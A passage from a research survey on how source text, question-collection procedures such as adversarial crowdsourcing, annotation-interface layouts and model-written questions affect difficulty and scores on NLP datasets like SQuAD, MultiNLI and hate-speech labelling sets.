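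Their benchmark also reuses part of MultiNLI, an earlier attempt to vary the source text. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MultiNLI, describes ten genres of written and spoken English, only five of which appear in the training data. Models are tested on a "matched" set with those five genres and a "mismatched" set with the other five. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), which describes a competition on this data, reports that each set has 2,000 examples per genre. In every genre, annotators read a sentence and wrote one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. However, the prompt varied with the type of genre, and the non-fiction version told annotators that the line came from an article.

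The comparison between matched and mismatched scores has fewer confounds than most, but it still mixes the difficulty of the genres with how well a model transfers to them. If the five new genres are easier than the five familiar ones, a model could transfer badly and still score the same on both sets. MultiNLI has no training data for the new genres that could be used to check this. Calderon and colleagues avoided the problem by using five genres that have enough training data, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel writing, and treating each in turn as the training genre.

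### Seven sources with little effect on difficulty

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, expected more demanding passages to lead to harder questions. They had crowdworkers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions, 620 on each of seven sources ranging from children's stories to passages from graduate admission exams. Workers had to pass a two-part test to qualify. For each question, they received a random passage from a pool with equal numbers from every source, which guards against the better writers all ending up with the same kind of text.

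Half of the questions came from ordinary collection and half from adversarial collection, in which workers tried to write questions that a model would get wrong. Other workers then answered all the questions, and the scores below are for those on which they agreed with the writer's answer. The researchers measured difficulty by the human-model gap, which is human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight models. All eight were trained on RACE, a dataset of English exams for Chinese middle and high schools.

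| Source of passages | Humans | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (children's stories) | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 |
| RACE (school exams) | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 |
| ReClor (graduate admission exams) | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 |
| Project Gutenberg (narrative books) | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| *Slate* (magazine articles) | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 |

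The gap averages 14.9 points across the sources, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Sugawara and colleagues call this variation small and conclude that the source does not significantly affect difficulty. Ranking the sources by gap puts children's stories at the top and graduate exams in the middle, which they did not expect. People scored higher on easier passages, but the models did not.

Measurable properties of the passages were no better at predicting the human-model gap. Its correlation with passage length was 0.01, and its correlation with a standard readability score, based on sentence and word length, was −0.08. The latter is statistically significant because there were thousands of questions, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The researchers had also predicted the opposite direction. The gap may narrow on complicated passages because people make more mistakes on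 them.

The source text affected the kinds of questions people wrote. The researchers labelled 980 questions by the kind of comprehension they required. Exam passages from ReClor and articles from *Slate* tended to produce questions about logic, while stories produced more questions about time and place. Texts for children often produced numerical questions when collected in the ordinary way. Numerical and logical questions were more common among the questions with the largest gaps between human and model performance, which may help to explain why the simplest stories were so hard for the models.

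I would not read "no significant effect" as "no effect", and the numbers in the table give some reason for caution.

 

Each source has roughly 400 agreed questions, so chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference between two sources. The difference between MCTest and *Slate* is 10.1 points, because people did 4.0 points better on MCTest's children's stories than on *Slate* and the models did 6.1 points worse. Comparing the two most extreme of the seven sources exaggerates the difference, but it is probably not all due to chance.

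### How both results can hold

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they report different measures. Miller and colleagues' main figures are drops in model scores, which include any drop caused by text that is harder for people too. Sugawara and colleagues subtract model accuracy from human accuracy, so a source that lowers both equally doesn't change their result.

Much of the contradiction disappears when Miller and colleagues' data are put on the second measure, the gap between human and model scores. For BERT-Large, the gap on the four new test sets ranges from 1.6 to 11.3 points, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Across Sugawara and colleagues' seven sources, it ranges from 11.0 to 21.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The two studies used different tasks and models, and models older than BERT-Large would show a wider spread. Still, Miller and colleagues called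 their result a substantial drop, while Sugawara and colleagues called a spread of similar size small.

The pattern differs between the two studies. SQuAD models do worst on informal writing, which is least like the Wikipedia text they trained on. In the other study, training on similar text seems to bring no advantage. RACE has the second-largest gap, even though the models had trained on RACE. The workers saw passages from its training set, so the models may have been trained on the same passages with other questions.

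Training data is one likely reason, since SQuAD models learn from Wikipedia alone, while RACE's passages cover various subjects. Delphi's small drop on Amazon is consistent with this, but the other MRQA models show that varied training data doesn't always help.

The format of the task may matter as much. An extractive question answering model trained on Wikipedia learns to mark answers in tidy sentences, and this may not carry over to rambling Amazon reviews. The average drop on Amazon was 24.8 points on exact match and 17.4 on F1, so many of the answers that no longer matched were still partly right. A multiple-choice model picks one of four options, so it can't lose points by marking an answer that is only partly right.

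The choice of sources also limits the comparison. Sugawara and colleagues used exams, books, magazine articles and Wikipedia, nearly all of it edited prose. Miller and colleagues also found only a small effect for edited prose, and their large drops came from Reddit and Amazon. A multiple-choice study with forum posts and reviews would test more fairly whether the two results really differ.

### Later results on the same test sets

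Miller and colleagues' test sets are now usually called SQuADShifts. The largest later evaluation to use them, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), tested over 350 models on SQuAD, the four new sets and 11 other datasets. The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All of them scored close to their original SQuAD results on the new Wikipedia set, which confirms the control result with a much wider range of models.

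The team measured robustness by how much better a model did on the other datasets than its SQuAD score would predict. Among models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD, neither size nor architecture affected robustness much. Models that had seen no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt, did better than predicted. The best of these matched the best fully fine-tuned model on the other datasets, despite scoring more than ten points lower on SQuAD. These results are averages over 15 datasets, most of which differ from SQuAD in more than their text, so they can't show how large the advantage is when only the source text changes.

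There seem to be no comparable results on SQuADShifts from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the Amazon effect for current models is unknown. Some newer work on other data suggests that source text still matters. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (*Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, 2025) found that models of GPT-4's generation became significantly less accurate when the examples in the prompt were about one topic, such as travel, and the test texts were about another, such as history. Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (*Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*) found that large language models perform poorly on specialist datasets in fields such as medicine and law. One reason they give is that these datasets require long answers, which is a difference in labelling as well as in text.

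A model whose score drops only slightly on a new source may still rely on shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data without real comprehension, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked SQuAD models by their reliance on shortcuts and compared this with the models' ranking on other datasets. The rankings agreed well for TriviaQA, with a correlation of 0.81, but hardly at all for Natural Questions, at 0.09. The correlation for SQuAD's own validation set was 0.70. The researchers attribute this partly to shortcuts that the datasets share. They didn't test SQuADShifts, but its questions were written under the same instructions as SQuAD's, so many of the same shortcuts probably work on them.

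Another way to vary the text is to keep the question and change the passage. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with passages that people had edited over time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of large language models was more than 30% lower on the passages least similar to the original version than on those most similar. Miller and colleagues could not keep the questions fixed in this way, because a question about a Wikipedia article can't be answered from a product review. The limitation of using edited passages is that an edited article is still an article on the same subject, so the result is weak evidence about how scores change between an encyclopaedia and a different kind of writing.

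## How much do scores change when only the way questions are collected changes?

Changing the question writers' instructions can lower a model's score more than changing the source text does. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write either ordinary questions or questions that a model would answer incorrectly, using the same pool of Wikipedia passages. A model trained on the ordinary questions scored 74.4 on exact match on new ordinary questions, but 31.5 points lower (42.9) on questions that a model had answered incorrectly. In Miller and colleagues' study, the average SQuAD model's exact-match score fell 24.8 points when it was tested on questions about Amazon reviews.

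### Three groups of writers, three training sets

The trial took seven months and cost about $50,000. Of the 984 workers, 741 wrote questions. They wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers, using the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles as passages. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a 2020 language model), and the third wrote with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. The two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question on which the model's F1 fell below 40%, so a worker who fooled it on all five questions doubled their pay. These groups received the instruction to fool the model, the bonus and live feedback together, so the trial measures only their combined effect.

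Each group produced about 50,000 questions, from which the team built three training sets per model. For BERT, they used every passage on which at least one of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model. If two had fooled it, for example, the "fooled" set got those two, the "random" set got any two of the five, and the "standard" set got two from the group that worked without a model. The three sets therefore have the same number of questions per passage, and about 11,300 questions each. The ELECTRA sets follow the same rule and have about 14,600 each.

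Most adversarial datasets keep only the questions the model got wrong, which mixes the effect of trying to fool it with the effect of discarding failed attempts. The random set helps separate these effects. The table gives exact-match scores for RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT that none of the workers had tried to fool.

| Training questions | Tested on fooled | Tested on random adversarial | Tested on standard |
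|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled | 49.2 | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| Random adversarial | 48.0 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| Standard | 42.9 | 67.0 | 74.4 |

In the bottom row, the score drops by 7.4 points when the writers were trying to fool BERT, and by another 24.1 when only the questions that fooled it count. Most of the drop therefore comes from the selection. Some of it may reflect wrong or ambiguous answers rather than harder questions, because those also fool a model. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

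The total loss splits in the same way as the one between SQuAD and NewsQA:

74.4 − 42.9 = (74.4 − 49.2) + (49.2 − 42.9) = 25.2 + 6.3

For BERT, the corresponding figures between SQuAD and NewsQA were 32.0 and 14.2. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but changing the collection procedure can evidently produce a gap in difficulty of similar size even when the kind of text stays the same.

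### The better procedure depends on the test set

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled a model, rather than on standard questions, raised its score by 6.3 points on a test set of such questions and lowered it by 6.5 on the standard test set. It also helped on adversarial data collected by others. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on three datasets from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), whose workers had tried to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. On the dataset collected against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model scored 21.9 when trained on questions that had fooled a model and 12.8 when trained on standard ones, a gain of 9.1 points. The gains on the other two datasets were at least six points.

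On the twelve MRQA datasets, most of which were not collected adversarially, standard questions usually made better training data. BERT did significantly better with them on nine datasets. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1 after training on standard questions and 23.5 after training on questions that had fooled a model.

Averaged over all twelve datasets, BERT scores 33.2 when trained on standard questions, 30.2 on random adversarial ones and 23.4 on fooled ones. RoBERTa scores 43.9, 42.6 and 38.0. Roughly 70 to 80% of the drop from standard to fooled questions appears only when the training set leaves out the failed attempts. On Bartolo and colleagues' datasets, RoBERTa did about as well with the random questions as with the fooled ones. A team that pays for adversarial questions would therefore do well to train on the failed attempts too, since they barely lower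 scores on adversarial tests and raise them nearly everywhere else.

DROP is an exception among the MRQA datasets. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it after training on standard questions, 34.1 after fooled ones and 38.1 after random adversarial ones. ELECTRA gained less than four points, and BERT did not gain. The gains fit the general pattern, because DROP's question writers had to submit questions that BiDAF couldn't answer. Another possible reason for them is that DROP requires arithmetic. In samples of 100 questions from the BERT part of the trial, 18 of the random adversarial questions and 11 of the fooled ones needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the standard ones. Workers seem to have noticed what BERT was bad at, and they also wrote fewer questions beginning with "when", which it tended to answer correctly.

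These results make cross-dataset claims about training data hard to interpret unless the claims state how the test set was collected. A researcher who tested a model trained on the model-fooling questions on Bartolo and colleagues' datasets would report that adversarial data makes models more robust. A researcher who tested the same model on BioASQ and SQuAD would report the opposite, even though both had scored it correctly.

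Bartolo and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier. They followed SQuAD's procedure but had workers keep trying until they wrote a question the model got wrong, and collected 12,000 questions against each of their three models. Training on these questions worked about as well as training on SQuAD when the test questions came from SQuAD or Natural Questions. But SQuAD dates from 2016 and used different workers and quality checks. Kaushik and colleagues collected their ordinary questions alongside their adversarial ones, from the same pool of workers, so their result is better evidence about the procedure.

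The earlier study is more useful for showing the effect of a stronger opponent. Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa in 44.0%. People also found the questions that beat RoBERTa harder, scoring 73.7 F1 on them and 78.5 on those that beat BiDAF. Questions collected against stronger opponents were less useful as training data for ordinary test sets. However, the difficulty was not specific to one opponent. Training on data collected against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's F1 to 39.9 on questions it could not answer after training on SQuAD, close to the 41.0 it reached with data collected against RoBERTa itself.

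### Training and grading the writers

Researchers can also get harder questions by managing the writers more closely. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned workers to four protocols for writing multiple-choice questions. Each worker read passages from sources such as letters, travel writing and phone calls, and wrote two questions per passage, each with four answer choices.

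In the baseline protocol, workers only wrote questions. In the justification protocol, they also wrote one to three sentences explaining the reasoning behind each question. In the expert and crowd protocols, workers took a tutorial with quizzes and then completed three practice rounds. After each round, they received feedback and the lowest-scoring fifth had to leave. Under the expert protocol, researchers graded the practice questions on whether they were answerable, how closely one had to read the passage, how creative they were and whether the wrong answers were tempting. Under the crowd protocol, researchers graded only the first round and then had the best 20% of the workers grade the rest.

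The team measured difficulty by the gap between human and model performance. Ten people answered a sample of about 500 questions from each protocol, and the gaps below are for questions on which all ten agreed. RoBERTa was trained on the RACE school exams, and UnifiedQA, a larger system, was trained on 15 question-answering datasets.

| Protocol | Cost per question | Gap for RoBERTa | Gap for UnifiedQA |
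|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Justification | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert | $3.76 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. There were only 340 unanimous questions for the baseline and 271 for the expert protocol, so the 6.9-point difference for RoBERTa has a margin of error of about five points. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

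The size of the change also depends on which questions are counted. When all the questions that ten people answered are included, not just those they agreed on unanimously, RoBERTa's gap to human accuracy rises only from 8.7 to 12.2 points, and UnifiedQA's falls slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0. Human accuracy was also lower on the expert questions (92.8%, compared with 95.9% on the baseline), which offsets much of the models' loss. Nangia and colleagues preferred the unanimous questions because they are less likely to be ambiguous, which is reasonable for measuring what models can't do. But requiring ten people to agree also removes questions that are simply hard for people, and it removed more from the expert set than from the baseline.

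The two cheaper substitutes for expert attention failed because the justifications were poor and the crowd graders were inconsistent. Nearly half of a sample of 100 justifications were duplicates or near-duplicates, and most of these were empty remarks that could apply to any question. The crowd graders agreed with each other much less than the experts did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.65 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The crowd protocol's questions became harder mainly after the first practice round, which was the one that experts graded.

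The team used the practice rounds both to teach workers and to dismiss some of them, so the trial can't separate the effect of better teaching from that of better workers. The harder questions also weren't clearly better training data. When the team trained RoBERTa on each protocol's questions and tested it on the others', no protocol produced substantially better results, although 1,500 questions may be too few to reveal a difference.

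### Natural language inference

The same split between test data and training data appears in natural language inference. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, started from MultiNLI's procedure, in which annotators write three sentences for each one they read, one per label. They then tried four changes, using Wikipedia as the source each time:

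- Annotators read a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.
- The three text boxes already contained the original sentence, for annotators to edit.
- The boxes contained a similar sentence from elsewhere in Wikipedia.
- Annotators saw two similar sentences and wrote one that was true only of the first and one that was false only of the first.

The two editing versions are close to being changes of interface, since annotators could delete the text and start again.

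The team collected 8,500 training examples with each version. They trained RoBERTa on these, then fine-tuned it on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a general test of language understanding. They also measured how often a model could predict the label from the second sentence alone. It should do no better than chance, which is one in three, but it can when annotators have habits such as using "never" to write a contradiction. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 sentences annotators wrote with "never" were contradictions.

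| Version | SuperGLUE average | Accuracy from second sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.2 | 57.9 |
| Paragraph | 70.3 | 48.3 |
| Edit the original sentence | 69.6 | 40.4 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 70.3 | 45.1 |
| Contrast | 69.2 | Not comparable (two labels) |

RoBERTa scored 67.3 with no inference training. Training on any of the five versions improved that score, but the baseline helped most. The baseline also gave the best results with XLNet, though the differences were smaller. Labels were much harder to guess in the editing versions, which is an advantage in a test set, but those versions were worse as training data. About ten annotators worked on each version, and many worked on several in turn. They wrote the baseline first, when they had received less feedback, so the order of the tasks can't explain its lead.

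Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, divided annotators into three groups with similar scores on a qualifying test. For the first group, linguists looked for patterns in the data after each of five weekly rounds, banned words that gave away a label and offered small bonuses for harder constructions, such as a sentence that shares no content words with the original. The second group also had a chatroom with the linguists, and the third worked without the linguists' involvement.

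By the end, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the ordinary data, 82% on the linguists' data and 84% on the chatroom group's data. The scores already differed in the first round, before the linguists intervened, at 84%, 82% and 86%. Adjusted for those starting differences, the linguists' constraints lowered the score by about three points in the linguist group and five in the chatroom group. Training on the harder data didn't improve accuracy on MultiNLI's mismatched genres or on ANLI, an adversarial inference dataset, and the chatroom made no measurable difference.

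A more drastic change is to stop asking people to write examples. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used software to pair existing sentences, either by finding similar ones or by translating foreign-language counterparts into English, and paid people only to label the pairs. Labelling is quicker than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many examples. The examples people wrote were still better training data for RoBERTa overall.

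This study also varied the source text. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy after training on sentence pairs in which the first sentence came from news and a worker wrote the second.

| Test sentences | Written by workers | Paired by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| News | 79.4 | 57.5 |
| Wikipedia | 76.1 | 61.6 |

Moving to Wikipedia lowers the score by 3.3 points, and moving to paired sentences lowers it by 21.9. Making both changes lowers it by 17.8, less than the second change alone, so adding the separate effects would give the wrong total. A model trained on the paired news sentences scored 65.8 on its own test set, which means 13.6 of the 21.9 points reflect harder or more poorly labelled data and 8.3 are transfer loss.

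It would be risky to draw strong conclusions from these numbers, because each test set has fewer than 240 examples and Vania and colleagues report the opposite pattern for a model trained on about 3,000 MultiNLI examples. That model scored 79.0 and 76.7 on the two news sets but 61.3 and 57.5 on the two Wikipedia sets, so its scores seemed to depend on the source text and hardly at all on the collection procedure.

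### Questions written with or without the answer in view

SQuAD's question writers could see the paragraph they were asking about, while the Google users whose searches were used in Natural Questions were looking for an answer they didn't have. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, argue that when writers can see the paragraph, their questions share an artificially large number of words with it. Questions from genuine searches avoid this but have a different, weaker bias, because annotators must find the answers afterwards and depend on what their search tools return.

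*TyDi QA* (2020), which introduced a multilingual dataset, adds that people who don't know the answer often ask vaguer questions. For example, someone who asks what sugar is made from may want a chemical formula or the name of a plant. It also says that by 2020 models had mostly solved datasets whose question writers saw the answer, such as SQuAD, but not those whose question writers didn't, such as Natural Questions. According to Asai and Choi's *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), the best models in January 2021 still scored below people on Natural Questions but above them on SQuAD. This suggests that questions are easier for models when their writers have seen the answer, but the datasets also differ in the length of the text to be searched and in where their unanswerable questions come from.

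Kaushik and colleagues' trial allows a tighter comparison, although they didn't design it for this purpose. Their passages came from Natural Questions, so they had both real searches and newly written questions about the same kind of text, the openings of Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa scored 70.6 on the real searches after training on 11,300 of them, and 51.0 after training on the same number of standard questions, whose writers could see the passage. The transfer loss was 19.6 points for RoBERTa, 17.5 for BERT and 16.1 for ELECTRA.

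Differences in where annotators end an answer explain only part of this, since RoBERTa still loses 15.7 points on F1. But different people asked the questions, and the written questions cover fewer passages, so the loss isn't purely an effect of seeing the answer. Results in the opposite direction vary too much to support any estimate. RoBERTa trained on all 23,100 real searches scored 32.7 on one sample of the standard questions and 64.5 on the other.

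Word overlap is the usual explanation for such losses, and some direct evidence supports it. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (2021) sorted SQuAD's questions by the share of their words that also appear in the passage, and found that BERT's exact match was lower on questions with less overlap. However, those questions may be harder for other reasons. To isolate the effect of wording, annotators for *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) took SQuAD questions that shared few words with the passage and rewrote them to share many, without changing their meaning. The paper's main result is that larger models and longer training improve lexical generalisation, which suggests that an overlap effect measured on a small or briefly trained model may overstate the effect for a larger one.

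Question writers who can see the passage don't have to copy its words. Bartolo and colleagues showed workers the passage but reminded them to avoid its vocabulary. The workers also had to write questions that a model would answer incorrectly, which was harder if they reused the passage's words. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions that RoBERTa answered incorrectly.

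### Questions written by a model

Researchers increasingly use language models to write their test questions. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested how this affects difficulty. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a dataset that tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies. The model wrote its questions from Wikipedia passages in the original datasets.

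The team had to change the procedure as well as the writers because GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the crowdworkers' instructions. They wrote new prompts that broke the task into steps, had the model produce several questions per passage and filtered out the bad ones. In the final samples, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The comparison used only valid questions on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer. The scores are accuracy for CondaQA and F1 for DROP.

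| Model tested | CondaQA, people | CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo | DROP, people | DROP, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On DROP, scores rose by 16.6 to 24.1 points and the models stayed in the same order. On CondaQA, scores rose less but the order changed, with GPT-4o moving from last to first and Llama from first to third. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated questions can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. They collected answers to only about 400 generated questions across both datasets, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

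The DROP result is confounded because the original writers had to write questions that BiDAF couldn't answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Some of the roughly 20-point difference may therefore come from removing the adversarial condition rather than from replacing people with a model. CondaQA doesn't have this problem, so its smaller differences are probably a better guide to the effect of changing the writer.

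Checking the questions by eye would not have revealed the loss of difficulty. Gill and colleagues showed 16 NLP researchers pairs of human-written and generated questions without saying which was which, and asked which followed the dataset's guidelines better. The researchers chose the generated question slightly more often for both datasets, and judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals. The team thinks the generated material followed the guidelines more closely because it was simpler. Newer models may write harder questions than GPT-4 Turbo did, but checking only their validity would not show whether they do.

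## How much do labels and scores change when only the annotation interface changes?

Rearranging the questions on an annotator's screen can change the share of tweets marked as offensive by about seven percentage points. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five screen layouts for the same labelling task, then trained and tested models on the labels from each layout.

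### Five layouts for the same tweets

The team took 3,000 English tweets from a corpus already labelled for hate speech, choosing a mix of tweets on which the earlier annotators had agreed and disagreed. In late 2022 they collected new labels from US residents on Prolific, a crowdwork platform. All the new annotators read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

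| Layout | What annotators saw | Offensive language (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single screen | The tweet with three options: hate speech, offensive language (they could tick both) or neither | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | One screen asking about hate speech, then one asking about offensive language | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | The same two screens in reverse order | 58.5 | 28.2 |
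| Batches, hate speech first | The hate speech question for all 50 tweets, then the offensive language question for the same 50 | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Batches, offensive language first | The same two batches in reverse order | 59.0 | 31.8 |

All the annotators had the same assignment, so these are changes of interface and not of procedure. The five groups were also demographically similar. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the layout most teams use, because it takes the fewest clicks.

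Some of the differences are better supported than others. The share of offensive tweets differs by 4.6 points between the two batch layouts, well beyond chance. The two tweet-by-tweet layouts differ by only 1.4 points on hate speech. Kern and colleagues report this difference as significant too, but two sets of 9,000 independent labels could differ by nearly that much by chance.

The team also took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and measured agreement between layouts with Krippendorff's alpha. For offensive language, alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the single screen and the other four layouts, and 0.70 to 0.74 among those four. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Different people labelled the tweets in each layout, and two groups using the same screen would also disagree, so these low values alone don't show that layout affects labels. The lower agreement with the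 single screen on offensive language is better evidence that it does.

### Testing each model on every layout's labels

Kern and colleagues set aside 750 tweets for testing and fine-tuned BERT separately on each layout's labels for the other 2,250. They scored every model on all five layouts' test labels, which gives 25 combinations of training and test layout for each kind of label, and averaged ten training runs for each combination. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and its accuracy on tweets that don't.

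An invented example with two layouts shows how to read such a table:

| Training labels | Tested on single-screen labels | Tested on two-screen labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single screen | 70 | 76 |
| Two screens | 71 | 77 |

The model trained on two-screen labels drops from 77 to 71 when it meets single-screen labels. That looks like poor generalisation, but a model trained on single-screen labels scores only 70 on them. The drop splits in the same way as the one between SQuAD and NewsQA:

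77 − 71 = (77 − 70) + (70 − 71) = 7 − 1

The 7 points come from how predictable each layout's labels are. The transfer loss is −1, so training on matching labels would not have helped.

The real results followed this pattern. Scores differed more between test layouts than between training layouts, most clearly on ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks tweets with the label above tweets without it. Models did no better when the training and test layouts matched. On a test set that combined all five layouts' labels, balanced accuracy ranged only from 77.2 to 80.2 for offensive language and from 68.1 to 70.4 for hate speech, depending on the training layout.

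Models tested on single-screen labels had below-average scores for offensive language and the highest scores for hate speech. When a researcher moves a model to a dataset labelled through another interface, its score may therefore fall or rise even if the text and the model's ability stay the same. Retraining on the new labels wouldn't necessarily remove the difference. A better check would be to relabel a sample of both test sets through one interface and see how much of the gap remains. Kern and colleagues also suggest using several layouts when building a dataset, so that no single layout determines the scores.

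Disagreement among annotators may explain why the test layout mattered more. The team kept all three labels for each tweet instead of taking a majority vote. If two annotators call a tweet offensive and one doesn't, even the best prediction is wrong for one label in three. A layout that makes people disagree more would therefore lower every model's score, whichever labels it was trained on.

Models with similar average scores can still disagree on individual tweets. For offensive language, the predictions of the four models trained on two-screen labels agreed closely, with alphas of 0.86 to 0.90. The model trained on single-screen labels agreed with them much less, with alphas of 0.68 to 0.75.

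### Question order, shortcuts and fatigue

Survey researchers have long known that the wording and order of questions affect the answers, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that findings from survey research can improve training data. Kern and colleagues borrow explanations from this field, including satisficing, which means choosing the first acceptable answer instead of weighing every option. On the single screen, a hurried annotator could tick "hate speech", the first option, without considering whether the tweet was also offensive. This would explain why few tweets were labelled offensive on that screen, but the hate speech label was also least common there, even though it was listed first.

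Another explanation is distinction bias, the tendency to exaggerate the difference between two things seen side by side. The tutorial may have encouraged this, because it defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech but then said that some tweets contain both. Kern and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. They write that they should have included a sixth layout with the order of the options on the single screen reversed.

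Fatigue could matter in the batch layouts, where annotators went through the same tweets twice. Each label was less common when it came second. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation, describes a 2024 follow-up on the same data, which found that people became slightly less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive as they went on. Either tiredness or practice could explain this. Fatigue doesn't explain why batches produced the most hate speech labels, since even when hate speech came second, its share (31.8%) was higher than in any layout without batches.

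An earlier experiment found a much larger effect of question order. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 annotators labelled the same 20 tweets. The rules for each layout come from slides on the study, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), and the shares come from Kern and colleagues. The last column is 100 minus the two reported shares.

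| Layout | When the other question appeared | Hate speech (%) | Offensive only (%) | Neither label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, three options | – | 41.3 | 40.0 | 18.7 |
| Hate speech first | Only after a "no" | 46.6 | 35.4 | 18.0 |
| Offensive language first | Only after a "yes" | 39.3 | 33.8 | 26.9 |

The order of the questions changed the share of hate speech by 7.3 points, compared with 1.4 in the tweet-by-tweet layouts of 2023. A likely reason is that some answers let annotators skip the second question. When hate speech came first, answering "yes" finished the tweet, and hate speech labels were more common than in the other layouts. When offensive language came first, answering "no" finished the tweet, and tweets with neither label were more common than in the other layouts. Survey respondents are known to give false answers to avoid follow-up questions. Kern and colleagues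 always asked both questions, so neither answer saved a click.

However, the two experiments used different tweets, and the rules also affected which questions annotators saw. An annotator who found a tweet hateful but politely worded might answer "no" to the offensive language question and never reach the question about hate speech.

The order of the tweets mattered even more. Annotators marked the same middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets, but only 33% after more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Beck recommends showing items in random order because of it, though twenty tweets are too few to estimate its size reliably.

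### Suggested labels

Interfaces increasingly show annotators a label a model has already chosen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of this with 410 annotators, mainly on 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines. Annotators chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends, and five people labelled each quote. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

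| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 people also chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority label | 47 | 79 (plain list) |

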